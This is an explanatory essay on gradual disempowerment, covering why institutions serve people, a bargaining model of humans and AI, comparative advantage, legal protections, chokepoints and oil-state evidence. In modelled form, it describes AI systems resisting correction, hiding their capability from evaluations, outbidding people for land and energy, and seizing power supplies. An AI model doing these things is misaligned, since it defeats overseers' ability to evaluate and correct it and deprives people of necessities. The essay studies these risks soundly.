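# Which human interests AI-driven institutions would still serve, and how to measure human influence over them

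## Why do institutions serve people now, and how could AI change that?

Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that people slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems take over their work, without any sudden seizure of power. Companies now need staff and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and newspapers need readers. These needs give even leaders who aren't especially kind a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If machines could do the work and bring in the revenue, that reason would weaken. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the idea, and by October 2026 it had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

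An *interest* is something that makes a person's life go better, whether or not they have any power to secure it. A baby, for example, has an interest in warmth. *Influence* is the ability to change an outcome, and a baby has a little of it because it can cry. *Leverage* is influence that comes from being able to withhold something another party needs, or to make that party worse off, as train drivers do when they strike. An *AI-driven institution* is a firm, state body or medium in which AI systems do most of the work and make or prepare most of the decisions. A ministry is therefore AI-driven if AI systems do its work and draft its orders, even if a minister signs every order in person.

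Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a life go better, and they usually sort the answers into three accounts. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and freedom from suffering are good for a person. On desire accounts, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list accounts include several goods, commonly knowledge, friendship and health, that benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Hunger is bad on all three accounts, but they differ on how good life would be for an idle and friendless person whose days were made delightful by a drug. Kulveit and colleagues think an AI-run economy might supply plenty of similar pleasures even while some necessities ran short.

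### The argument in six steps

Unlike most accounts of AI catastrophe, the argument of Kulveit and colleagues requires neither deliberate misuse nor an AI system that turns on its makers.

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems respond to what people do, and by and large they produce what people want. Nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. Two things keep it so: deliberate human acts, such as voting and buying, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought. The reliance is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
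3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both supports weaken, and the results might drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough, and especially if it happens everywhere at once, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes. At the extreme they cannot even keep themselves alive.

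In this argument, the *alignment of an institution* is the degree to which what it produces satisfies what people want. This standard is modest, and Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that present institutions are just or satisfy everyone. *Gradual disempowerment*, an 80,000 Hours profile for people choosing a career, lists war and pollution as clear exceptions alongside the long growth in population, wealth and lifespan.

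The argument depends mostly on step 3, the claim that if institutions rely less on people, people might get worse results. This claim is about incentives, and it is uncertain. Critics dispute it and the nearby steps on several grounds. For example, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies an assumption of uninterrupted AI progress in this whole family of scenarios.

### Explicit and implicit alignment

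People maintain *explicit* alignment deliberately. *Implicit* alignment results from an institution's need for human work and cooperation, even if nobody intends it.

People influence the economy explicitly through boycotts, when they stop buying from a firm to change what it does. They also influence it implicitly by working and spending, which Kulveit and colleagues illustrate with coffee. A person in a rich country can count on buying a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of them acting in their own interest, keep a long supply chain going. The customer can pay because they also do work that somebody wants. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so most economic activity depends on people as both workers and consumers. A customer without wages or other income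 would want coffee just as much, but that would no longer give anyone a reason to grow it.

Elections are the explicit mechanism that makes states serve people, and the implicit one is the government's need for its own population. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights, an argument Kulveit and colleagues take partly from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly. Dictators face a weaker form of the same pressure, because their police come from the population and can refuse orders.

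The best evidence that this dependence matters comes from rentier states, whose governments live on oil revenue or similar income and have little need to tax their citizens. These governments can be less responsive to their citizens, and they have the money to keep elites and the army loyal. The comparison with AI is suggestive but incomplete, because these governments depend less on taxpayers but still need human clerks and soldiers.

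Culture, taken broadly, covers beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. People steer it explicitly when, for example, they decide what schools will teach. They also steer it implicitly, because ideas have always needed people to carry them. A useful craft or a good way of settling quarrels spread partly because the communities that had it did better, and a custom that wrecked its community tended to vanish along with it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this safeguard was imperfect, but it did limit the damage to some extent. If AI systems came to write, select and pass on most cultural material, that limit could disappear, and a harmful idea could outlast the people it harmed.

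Culture also makes alignment harder to measure, because it shapes what people want. A medium that created a craving in its audience and then satisfied it would score well under a definition of alignment based only on wants. Someone who holds an objective-list view, on which some things are good for people whether or not they want them, would say that the audience was badly served.

The explicit and implicit supports depend on each other, despite their separate names. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. A boycott requires customers with money, and most customers get their money from wages. Elections also depend on people's work. A ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, but somebody has to carry out the result. Until now that has meant a great many officials, judges and soldiers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate if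 a government ignored the count.

### Why people might hand over the work

People would be giving up an arrangement that suits them fairly well. The proposed explanation is that each step benefits whoever takes it. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and states in military or economic rivalry face the same pressure. Developers can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers who hire people must also deal with minimum wages, safety standards and social contributions, and Kulveit and colleagues found few equivalents for AI. Firms and workers who expect automation also invest less in human skills, which makes automation more likely.

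80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which a financial firm brings in AI traders that beat its human ones, and rivals copy it. The early adopters see this as a success. Later, a corporate board tries to change course against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price drops because the AI systems had the better strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the software behind key public services well enough to change it. The first signs that the systems are pursuing measures of success that do not quite match what is good for people appear only after that.

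*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably first lose ground to teams of humans with AI assistants, rather than to AI working alone. If those teams win because they are faster, and their work expresses different values from the work of unaided people, then the values expressed in important work could change while people still held every job, and counting human jobs would not detect the change.

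As of August 2026, 40.5% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but that use took up only 5.3% of all working hours, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. This nationally representative survey measures time spent using the tools, not the share of work the tools do. The leading AI developers are much further along. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, by the company's own measure, its model Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August and worked with people on more than 90%, but ran no part of it fully on its own.

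### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes of this process. In *relative* disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but stay well off. In *absolute* disempowerment, they lose the means to meet even basic needs.

People's share of influence over the economy can shrink even as they grow richer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that people direct 70% of an economy's spending today, that the amount they direct grows by 2% a year, and that the whole economy grows by 10% a year. After thirty years, if the population stays the same, people can buy about 1.8 times as much as before, and most of them would be satisfied with that. But the economy has grown more than seventeenfold, and the share of spending that people direct has fallen to about 7%. AI systems and the institutions built around them direct the rest,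 perhaps into ever more computing infrastructure. During this time, people could live on dividends or a basic income while labour's share of GDP fell towards zero.

Government could follow the same pattern. Crime might fall, services improve and elections take place on schedule, while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors did, but whose cultures are marginal within the states around them. Human culture as a whole might likewise stay active but become marginal.

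Absolute disempowerment would require further causes. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, leaving people unable to afford necessities even if the economy were rich by standard measures. Once humans had little to spend, producers might also stop making resource-intensive goods that only humans want. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, drawing on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. A decade of good pay would therefore be weak evidence that wages will stay high.

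The two outcomes are harder to separate than the terms imply. Kulveit and colleagues discuss the absolute kind by comparing people to cattle on an industrial farm, housed and fed by systems they neither understand nor affect. Such cattle still get food, but they have no say in the arrangement and no protection if the farmer's plans change.

### How a loss in one system spreads

Harmful influence passes between the economy, the state and public opinion as easily as helpful influence does, so a healthy state may not be able to rescue a failing economy, and public opinion may not be able to rescue the state. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape both policy and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI could do the same, with a growing budget.

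If AI took over most paid work and wages collapsed, the state could restore household incomes by taxing the profits and sending everyone a payment, but this would weaken citizens' influence over the state. A government that draws its money from its citizens has to care whether they are productive and willing to cooperate. Once it paid them instead, citizens would lose the leverage that comes with funding the state, and the state would gain leverage over them because it could cut the payment or attach conditions to it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, since citizens would then depend on the state staying aligned with their interests while its own reasons for doing so grew weaker.

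Pensioners already live on transfers, and most democracies treat them rather well. But pensioners can vote, many paid in for decades, and working people still fund and staff the government. It is hard to infer from past events how secure pensioners would be without those workers.

Other fixes have the same flaw. A state that regulates AI-made media to protect its citizens gains power over how they see the world. Giving citizens more direct control over the state means that any influence AI-made media have had on their opinions also affects the state.

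Writers disagree about where the spiral would begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it would begin with culture, as distorted values lead to distorted politics, then to poor regulation of the economy, then to faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. This order is plausible, since people draw on their values when they vote and make rules. The paper's evidence is the effect of recommendation algorithms on elections and public trust, for which it cites a 2014 book chapter. That is thin support for such a large claim. Kulveit and colleagues don't name a single starting point. They argue that the pressure to adopt AI acts on firms, governments and media separately, and that a weakness in any of them can be turned against the others.

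### Whom institutions serve, and who has a say

Kulveit and colleagues define alignment in terms of whether people get what they want, while disempowerment concerns whether people can command resources and affect outcomes. The argument links the two with the prediction that people who lose their influence will eventually stop getting what they want.

That prediction could fail. 80,000 Hours allows that a society controlled by benevolent AI systems, where people are happy and flourishing, might look like a utopia. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the permanent loss of influence by a numerous and prosperous humanity as a separate outcome from extinction. People can also gain influence without being better served. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would satisfy citizens better in the long run, although it would give them more influence.

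A country's institutions could serve people well while giving them little say, or the reverse, so the two need separate evidence. Health, safety and household income help show whom the institutions serve. Evidence that people have a say would be some sign that the outcome would have been different if they had wanted something else. The economic, political and cultural metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose are attempts to provide it.

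## Which human interests would AI-driven institutions still have reason to serve?

People who lost their influence might still get what they want if institutions had other reasons to provide it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats this as a bargaining problem between humanity and the AI systems in use. The two sides divide a stock of resources, and the paper uses this model to identify when people end up better off than they were before AI.

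In the paper, Mohseni argues that mutual need and shared laws will stop protecting people as AI comes to depend less on them. Some economists, AI executives and legal scholars instead expect people and AI to form something like a mutualism, biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. They think the two sides will need each other, or at least accept the same laws, and that this will keep the relationship good for people whatever goals the AI systems have.

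The model also covers institutions that people still control. If AI remains a tool, the second party is the group that controls it, and the same equations describe how that group treats everyone else. Words such as "prefer" describe only what a party reliably does, so the model applies whether or not AI systems have minds.

### The parts of the model

People get a share x of one unit of resources, and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands, so each additional bit of resources helps them less than the one before. Before AI, people have all the resources and s equals 1, which gives a pre-AI baseline payoff of about 0.632. AI then raises s, so people need only a smaller share, x_h, to be as well off as before. If s rises to 4, x_h is a quarter.

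The AI's capability, κ, is how much it achieves towards its own goal with each unit of resources. It works at full productivity as long as people get at least a share x̄, which keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If people get less, the AI's productivity drops to a fraction θ of the full level, which is called its independence. At θ = 0 it produces nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it loses nothing if they stop working.

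The AI may also care about people. Its payoff is a weighted average, with weight α on the human payoff and 1 − α on its own goal. Mohseni calls α *alignment*, but *care* is a safer name because α measures a motive, whereas an institution's alignment depends on what it produces.

If bargaining fails, people lose a fraction δ of their pre-AI payoff, perhaps in a fight or because the AI outbids them for land, energy and materials. The AI loses a fraction γ of what it could produce with all the resources. Neither side accepts an agreement that gives it less than it would get if bargaining failed. For people, that amount can be well below their pre-AI payoff, so a peaceful agreement could leave them better off than no agreement but still worse off than before AI.

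| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Productivity of resources in human hands (1 before AI) | 4 |
| x_h | Share people need to be as well off as before AI | 0.25 |
| x̄ | Share that keeps human labour and institutions going | 0.05 |
| θ | Independence of the AI | varies |
| κ | Capability of the AI | 10 or 100 |
| α | Care for people, from 0 to 1 | 0 at first |
| δ | Fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if bargaining fails | 0.5 |
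| γ | Fraction of its potential output that the AI loses if bargaining fails | 0 at first |
| p | Bargaining power of the AI, from 0 to 1 (speed, patience and similar advantages) | varies |

### When exchange is enough

An AI with no care for people gives them resources only to keep its own output up. Their cooperation accounts for a fraction 1 − θ of that output, so the AI will not give up more than that fraction of the resources. People need x_h to be no worse off than before and x̄ to keep working. A deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other therefore exists only if

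θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

In the example, the larger of the two shares is 0.25, so θ has to be below 0.75, meaning that more than a quarter of the AI's output must depend on people. An AI with κ = 100 and θ = 0.6 produces 60 alone and 75 if it gives people a quarter of the resources, so it has a reason to give them that share. At θ = 0.8 it produces 80 alone and would lose by giving up a quarter. The most it would give is a fifth, which leaves people with a payoff of 0.55, below the baseline.

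Under this condition, the exchange ends when the AI becomes independent of humans, regardless of how capable it is. A more capable AI gains more from human cooperation, but it could also achieve more alone, and the two effects cancel.

Even if a good deal exists, people may not get it. Suppose θ = 0.5, so the AI would accept any human share up to a half. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, people get about 26% of the resources, just over what they need. If the AI's bargaining power is 0.85, they get about 15% and a payoff of 0.45. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values and found that the condition for exchange held in 62.3% of them, but people ended up above their baseline without any care in only 36.8%. The difference is due to bargaining power. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

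Competition between AI systems for human partners would raise the human share to 1 − θ, the full value of what people contribute, but no higher. At θ = 0.8, that limit is one fifth.

People also have leverage if they can inflict losses on the AI. The AI then accepts a human share of up to 1 − θ + γ. A fully independent AI would leave people a quarter of the resources if they could otherwise destroy more than a quarter of its potential output. This arrangement is closer to deterrence than to partnership, because the AI would do better if people did not exist. It also weakens as the AI's potential output grows, since losing 10 units is serious for an AI that can produce 20 but minor for one that can produce 1,000.

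Mohseni assumes rather than derives that independence rises with capability. For θ to reach 1, AI would have to do all the work people do, and robots would have to build and run the whole supply chain for computing. New tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the dependence need not end.

AI systems' dependence on people might not protect people even while it lasts. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems as lineages that compete to spread. The copies in a lineage share software and data centres, so a single failure can disable many of them at once, and people help to restore them. If people mainly restore the lineages that have helped them, helpfulness improves a lineage's chances of recovery, and natural selection can favour it even though helping is a burden. If people restore helpful and unhelpful lineages alike, the helpful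 ones carry a burden that their rivals avoid, and they lose ground. Shops are in a roughly similar position, since they all need customers, but customers who always buy the cheapest product give no shop a reason to treat people better than its rivals do.

Lo and Zhao also find that the insurance loses its value once AI lineages can restore themselves well enough, even if people judge perfectly which ones deserve help. People may stop judging before then, since judging takes effort and everyone shares the benefit.

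### How much care an independent AI would need

At θ = 1, and with no costs that people can impose, an AI that does not care about people has no reason to leave them anything. For an AI that does care, leaving them the share x_h costs κx_h of its own output and gives people 0.632. It does this willingly only if the human gain, weighted by α, is larger than the loss, weighted by 1 − α. The care needed is therefore at least

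κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632).

With x_h = 0.25, this is about 0.80 at κ = 10 and about 0.98 at κ = 100. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would need slightly more, 0.87 and 0.99.

The exact values mean little because they depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. If the human payoff ran from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, the same situation at κ = 10 would give 0.28 instead of 0.80. But for any fixed choice of units, the care needed approaches 1 as κ grows, provided that the AI can always use more resources toward its goal.

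AI variants that care about people also have to survive competition with those that don't. Suppose variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and caring variants leave a quarter of their resources to people while uncaring ones leave nothing. Mohseni shows that the uncaring variants take over unless they can expect to lose at least a quarter of their resources to sanctions, which include customers leaving and developers retiring a model. If monitors catch half of the offenders, the penalty has to be at least half of an offender's resources. Monitoring by other AI systems is fragile because there are fewer reliable monitors as uncaring variants spread.

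An institution may also care about the wrong thing, such as a satisfaction score that only partly tracks how people are doing. In the model, an AI with α = 0.9 that cares about an equal mix of human payoff and a constant behaves like one with α = 0.82 that cares about human payoff directly.

### Four kinds of interest

Mohseni gives people a single payoff, but an institution might keep supplying some parts of that payoff long after it stopped supplying others. Four kinds of interest differ in how long an institution might keep serving them.

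AI-driven institutions would still have reason to serve the interests that keep people useful to them. A hospital that needs nurses has a reason to keep them healthy and trained, and x̄ in the model is the cost of this upkeep. The hospital has this reason only while the nurses' work is worth more than their upkeep, and only for the care that the work requires, so it has more reason to treat a working nurse's back injury than a retired nurse's arthritis. The upkeep can also be worth far less than what people had before. If people in the example had almost nothing to fall back on, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would pay them only x̄, which is worth less than a third of the baseline.

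Draught horses show what happens to a population protected only by its usefulness. That protection lasted until the early twentieth century, when tractors and motor vehicles replaced them and the United States lost most of its horses and mules. Their feed had become cheaper over time, but this did not save them, because the city land used for stables and the time spent looking after them had more profitable uses. People, unlike horses, can own property, strike, sue and vote.

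Defenders of mutualism can point to mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. They descend from free-living bacteria and have persisted inside much larger hosts for well over a billion years. But most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, which gives the host control over them. Mohseni also mentions a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a chemical pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary. People in a similar position would be well supplied but have no influence over the institutions that supplied them, and they would be supplied only as long as those institutions needed them.

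Other interests, such as entertainment and many medicines, take few resources to supply. In the law article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine an AI that pays its human workers with vaccine formulas because it can produce them with so few resources. An AI would still need some reason to supply such things, since an independent AI with no care for humans would not give up even the smallest amount. But it would need less care to supply them than to supply things that take more resources for the same benefit. Suppose κ is 100 and a set of medicines takes a thousandth of all resources and raises the human payoff by 0.1. By the same calculation as before, an AI would supply them if its care were above 0.5. Land and food that take a fifth of all resources and raise the payoff by 0.4 would need care above 0.98.

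If people can still obstruct an institution, it has another reason to keep them entertained, because entertainment may take fewer resources than other ways of preventing obstruction. In that case, good entertainment would be a sign that people still had some leverage, though they might soon lose it.

The interests most at risk are those that depend on scarce resources such as land, energy and food. Technology can reduce how much land or energy a person needs, but only up to a point, and AI systems can use the same resources. Markets have sometimes moved necessities away from people who could not pay for them. Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives two examples. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, and nearby households sometimes run short. In India, cash crops are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in the late 1800s. In both cases,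 local resources went to produce goods for richer people far away. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-run businesses could outbid people in the same way.

People also have an interest in being able to correct an institution when it goes wrong. For an institution that wants to reach its own goal, this interest is awkward to serve, because every successful correction takes it away from the goal. Mohseni models the problem by letting people value control as well as consumption, and by assuming that no amount of consumption makes up for losing all control. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people then stay above their baseline only if

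α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c).

Here c is the weight people put on control, ρ is the probability that they use it to correct the AI, and g is the value the AI gets from its goal, which cannot exceed 1. With c = 0.2, g = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the level of care the AI needs before it will accept oversight is about 0.67. If better oversight raises ρ to 0.9, that level rises to 0.78, because the AI has more to lose from oversight that works. Capability does not appear in the formula, so a moderately capable institution may already have reason to resist correction. Whether correction matters morally even when people's other needs are met is a separate question.

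Correction also requires people to know when to step in. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. In Mohseni's model, if highly capable AIs are not too common and lose little by hiding their capability, they all hide it, including those that care about people. People could then no longer rely on evaluations to know when to step in.

### Comparative advantage

The best-known reason to expect that people will stay useful comes from trade theory. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that people could still have well-paid work even if AI becomes better than them at every task. Computing power is limited, so using it for one task means giving up another. Suppose a given amount of it can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient,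 they produce $2,200 together. If the AI sees the patient, it produces $1,000, and the human earns whatever they can elsewhere. The human is five times worse at medicine but has a comparative advantage in it, because they give up much less by practising it.

Mohseni replies that this shows only that people add something, whereas they need to add more than x_h. In a rough application of the model to Smith's example, the AI produces $2,000 alone and $2,200 with the doctor, so the human contribution is about 9% of the total. If AI has made people's resources four times as productive, they need 25%, and 9% leaves them employed but worse off than before AI. If it has made them twenty times as productive, they need only 5%, and 9% is enough. The two positions are therefore compatible, and the remaining disagreement is about quantities that nobody can measure yet. *Why I'm worried about job loss*,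 an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that comparative advantage is consistent with very low wages and mass displacement.

Smith's argument has an important exception, which Smith acknowledges. People do not need computer chips to live, but they do need energy. If a shortage of chips limits AI, it makes economic sense to save them for the most valuable tasks and hire people for the rest. If the shortage is of energy, keeping workers alive uses energy that AI needs, and it could make economic sense to let people starve. Salib and Goldstein reach the same conclusion with an imaginary AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It hires people to look after its servers when chips are scarce, but when energy is scarce, it does the work itself because it uses less energy than they would. It then also has a strong incentive to seize the power supply.

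Smith doubts that energy will be the only limit. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that other things also limit the supply of computing power. But when republishing the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that good jobs were possible but not guaranteed, and called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. This concession implies that comparative advantage would protect people's jobs only if political influence had already protected their land and energy.

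### Limited goals and AI that leaves people alone

The result that an independent AI must care almost perfectly about people assumes that its goal is insatiable, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes more and more valuable to it compared with what people would get from that unit. An investment fund told to maximise its returns has such a goal, but a water company told to supply one city has little use for more land once the pipes work.

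Mohseni ran the 16,384 combinations of parameter values under both assumptions. About 42% of them required care of 0.9 or more when the value of the goal grew with capability, compared with none when it did not. This strongly supports giving institutions limited goals, but it does not remove the need for care. With limited goals, the median care needed was still 0.51 in the combinations where the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could leave people much worse off if bargaining failed. Exchange alone was enough in 36.8% of combinations under both assumptions.

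Growth could have a similar effect. If AI made resources in human hands more productive as fast as it became more capable, people would need an ever smaller share, and the care needed would level off. For example, when s equals κ, the care needed stays at about 0.73 however large both become. But people's need for land, food and energy cannot shrink indefinitely, so this effect would not last forever.

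Another objection is that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, compares people in such a future to today's hunter-gatherers, who control so little that hardly anyone's plans depend on defeating them. If they ran the world's major governments, others would have reason to fight them. AI could more easily eliminate a humanity with little influence, but would have less reason to. Barnett expects people to end up with something like a comfortable retirement.

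Mohseni agrees in part. If the AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, then δ is 0 and people keep their pre-AI baseline, though they still lose the partnership because nothing obliges the AI to share the gains. Competition for the same land and energy is therefore more of a concern than hostility. People who clear a forest usually have nothing against the animals in it. Barnett doubts that AI would treat people like wild animals, arguing in part that trade generally leaves both sides better off. But a critic in the post's comments points out that the terms of a deal depend on the alternative. As AI systems stood to lose less from a conflict and people had less to offer, the best deal available to people would get steadily worse.

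Barnett's argument therefore works well for institutions with limited goals, and less well for those that can always use more land and power.

### Law in place of care

Institutions may not need to care about people if they obey the law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire in. They would look for low prices, people they knew and liked, and protection against theft, and would care much less whether the inhabitants shared their values. Hanson thinks people should judge a future full of highly capable machines the same way. If the machines respect property, people's savings should buy them a comfortable life in such a rich economy, even if nobody wants to employ them.

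Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, and use game theory to explain why this could keep the peace. In their example, humans and an AI each get 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But if they can also trade under enforceable contracts, and each trade earns each side 3, both will have gained more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades, so both have a reason to keep the peace.

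This works only as long as the trades are worth something to the AI. If its gain per trade fell to 0.003, it would need more than 1.6 million trades to make peace worthwhile, and if the gain fell to zero, no number would be enough. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal would stop protecting people who had nothing left to offer. The same limitation applies to their examples of groups that hold secure property without political rights, such as foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote. Salib and Goldstein argue that governments do not tax these groups into ruin because doing so would destroy the benefits of dealing with them.

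Hanson's version does not require people to be useful. It relies on the machines using the same law among themselves as they use with people, so that an AI that robbed people would also weaken the rules protecting its own property. In Mohseni's terms, this harm to the AI is a positive γ, and it could be large. Its size depends on whether the machines could make an exception for people without making each other worry that their own property was less safe.

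The Portuguese Inquisition, a case Salib and Goldstein quote for another purpose, suggests that such exceptions are costly but possible. It seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Creditors could not recover loans from merchants it had imprisoned, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese traders in general. The Inquisition continued despite this damage to trade.

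Mohseni considers a case in which people can still halt the move to more independent AI. If they expect worse terms afterwards, they have reason to halt it, even if both sides could gain by continuing. A binding promise about the later terms would solve this, and people are most likely to get a good one while they can still refuse. But the promise has to constrain an AI that may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it.

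Laws would keep people above the baseline if they still bound AI after people had lost all leverage. According to Mohseni, these laws would have to be enforced by another AI, whose care for people would matter, or by a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. If a group of people controlled the enforcing AI, everyone else would depend on how much that group cared about them.

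## Which people would keep their leverage?

An institution can depend on human work without any particular worker having leverage over it. A hospital cannot run without cleaners, but if it can replace any one of them within a week, a cleaner who bargains alone cannot demand much.

Mohseni proves a version of this by splitting humanity, which the bargaining model otherwise treats as one party, into groups. Several identical groups can each supply something an AI needs, and the AI needs only one of them. Each group names the payoff it wants, and the AI, which cares about none of them, picks the group that asks for the least. The others get only what they would have if bargaining failed, so each would do better by asking for slightly less than the winner. The groups keep lowering their demands until the winner gets no more than the losers.

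Suppose three regions could each host the data centres an AI runs on. In this invented example, people in each region had a payoff of 0.63 before AI and would have 0.3 without a deal. If one region asked for 0.6, another would ask for 0.5, and the bidding would fall to 0.3. If their payoffs without a deal were instead 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the first region could win the deal and get up to 0.3, still less than half of what its people had before.

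This happens no matter how much the AI depends on data centres. The regions could avoid it by bargaining together, as workers do in a trade union, and a region with the only suitable site would never face it. Leverage belongs to whoever controls a *chokepoint*, meaning something the AI needs and cannot get elsewhere. Governments that restrict the supply of advanced chips might keep some human leverage over AI, but most people control no chips.

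In a computed example, Mohseni gives 5% of the population control of a chokepoint. This elite stays better off than before AI, even if the AI does not care about people at all, until the AI can produce about 92% of its output without human help. For the other 95% to be as well off as before AI, the AI's care for people, on a scale from 0 to 1, must reach 0.81 when it can produce half its output alone, and 0.96 when it can produce 90%. When the AI can produce half its output alone, the average payoff returns to its pre-AI level once care reaches 0.73, so with care between 0.73 and 0.81, people would be better off on average while 95% of them were worse off.

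The gap between the two groups comes from Mohseni's assumptions. The elite has more than twice the bargaining power of everyone else combined, and would lose 20% of its pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed, compared with 80% for the rest. When Mohseni gave the rest the same advantages, they needed no care at the halfway point. The undercutting result is a good reason to expect people who can replace each other to bargain badly, but it does not establish the size of the gap.

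### Governments that do not need taxes

The oil industry shows that control of a chokepoint can change hands. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies controlled the shipping and marketing of almost all the world's oil and kept most of the profits, even on oil from other countries (Andersen and Ross 2014, *The Big Oil Change*). Exporting countries then began to act together through OPEC, and almost all the exporters in the developing world seized the companies' assets. From the 1970s, much more of the money went to the exporting countries' governments.

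This made many of them rentier states. In a widely used definition, such a state receives its income directly from foreigners, and only a few people help generate it. The theory is that citizens who pay little tax will demand little say in government.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether oil exports make countries less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He controlled for income, religion and how democratic each country had been five years earlier, among other things. A country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports, which employ more people and bring the state less money, did not. The effect was largest in poor countries. The model predicts that a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the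 democracy score of a country of twenty million people by 0.93 points if income per head was $800, and by 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

The study offers weaker evidence that taxes are the reason. When Ross added a measure of how far governments relied on personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17%. In similar tests, it fell by about 7% when he added government spending and 6% when he added military budgets. The effect of taxes also faded when Ross allowed two or three years for it to appear. These tests were crude, but they suggest that low taxes may be only a modest part of how oil protects authoritarian governments.

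A more basic objection is that some countries may have had lasting features, such as weak courts, that made them both authoritarian and reliant on oil. Comparing each country with its own past helps remove this problem, and Ross reported in a footnote that oil's effect was not statistically significant in such a model. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) built its challenge on this point, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold democracy back.

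Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data, still comparing countries with their own past, and found that oil's effect on democracy depended on the period. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 of oil per head. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic about as often as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500 per head. This is fairly strong evidence that oil began to obstruct democracy once governments collected the money, though it covers only about three decades.

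The effect is far from universal. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their peers. Timor-Leste became a stable democracy despite being one of the most oil-dependent countries in the world.

How much of this applies to AI depends partly on who collects the income. If AI companies kept most of it, the situation would resemble the oil industry before the 1970s, and the companies would have the leverage. If governments lived on taxes from AI, they would be more like rentier states. The evidence is also more about how dictatorships survive than how democracies decay. Ross noted that large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. But fuel exports were worth only about 13% of Norway's GDP in 1995, so its government still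 had to answer to a large economy of working taxpayers, which a government in a fully automated economy would not have to do.

An experiment in *Accountability and taxation* tested what makes taxpayers demand more from those who spend their money. Tax revenue differs from a windfall because citizens earned the money and possessed it before the government took it. Taxation raised the demand for accountability when both conditions held. A tax on an AI company's profits would meet neither condition for most citizens. If everyone owned shares and paid tax on the dividends, they would have possessed the money but not worked for it. This casts some doubt on the hope that taxing dividends would make governments answer to people as taxing wages may have done. However, one experiment cannot settle how whole populations would behave, and people do complain about taxes on inherited wealth.

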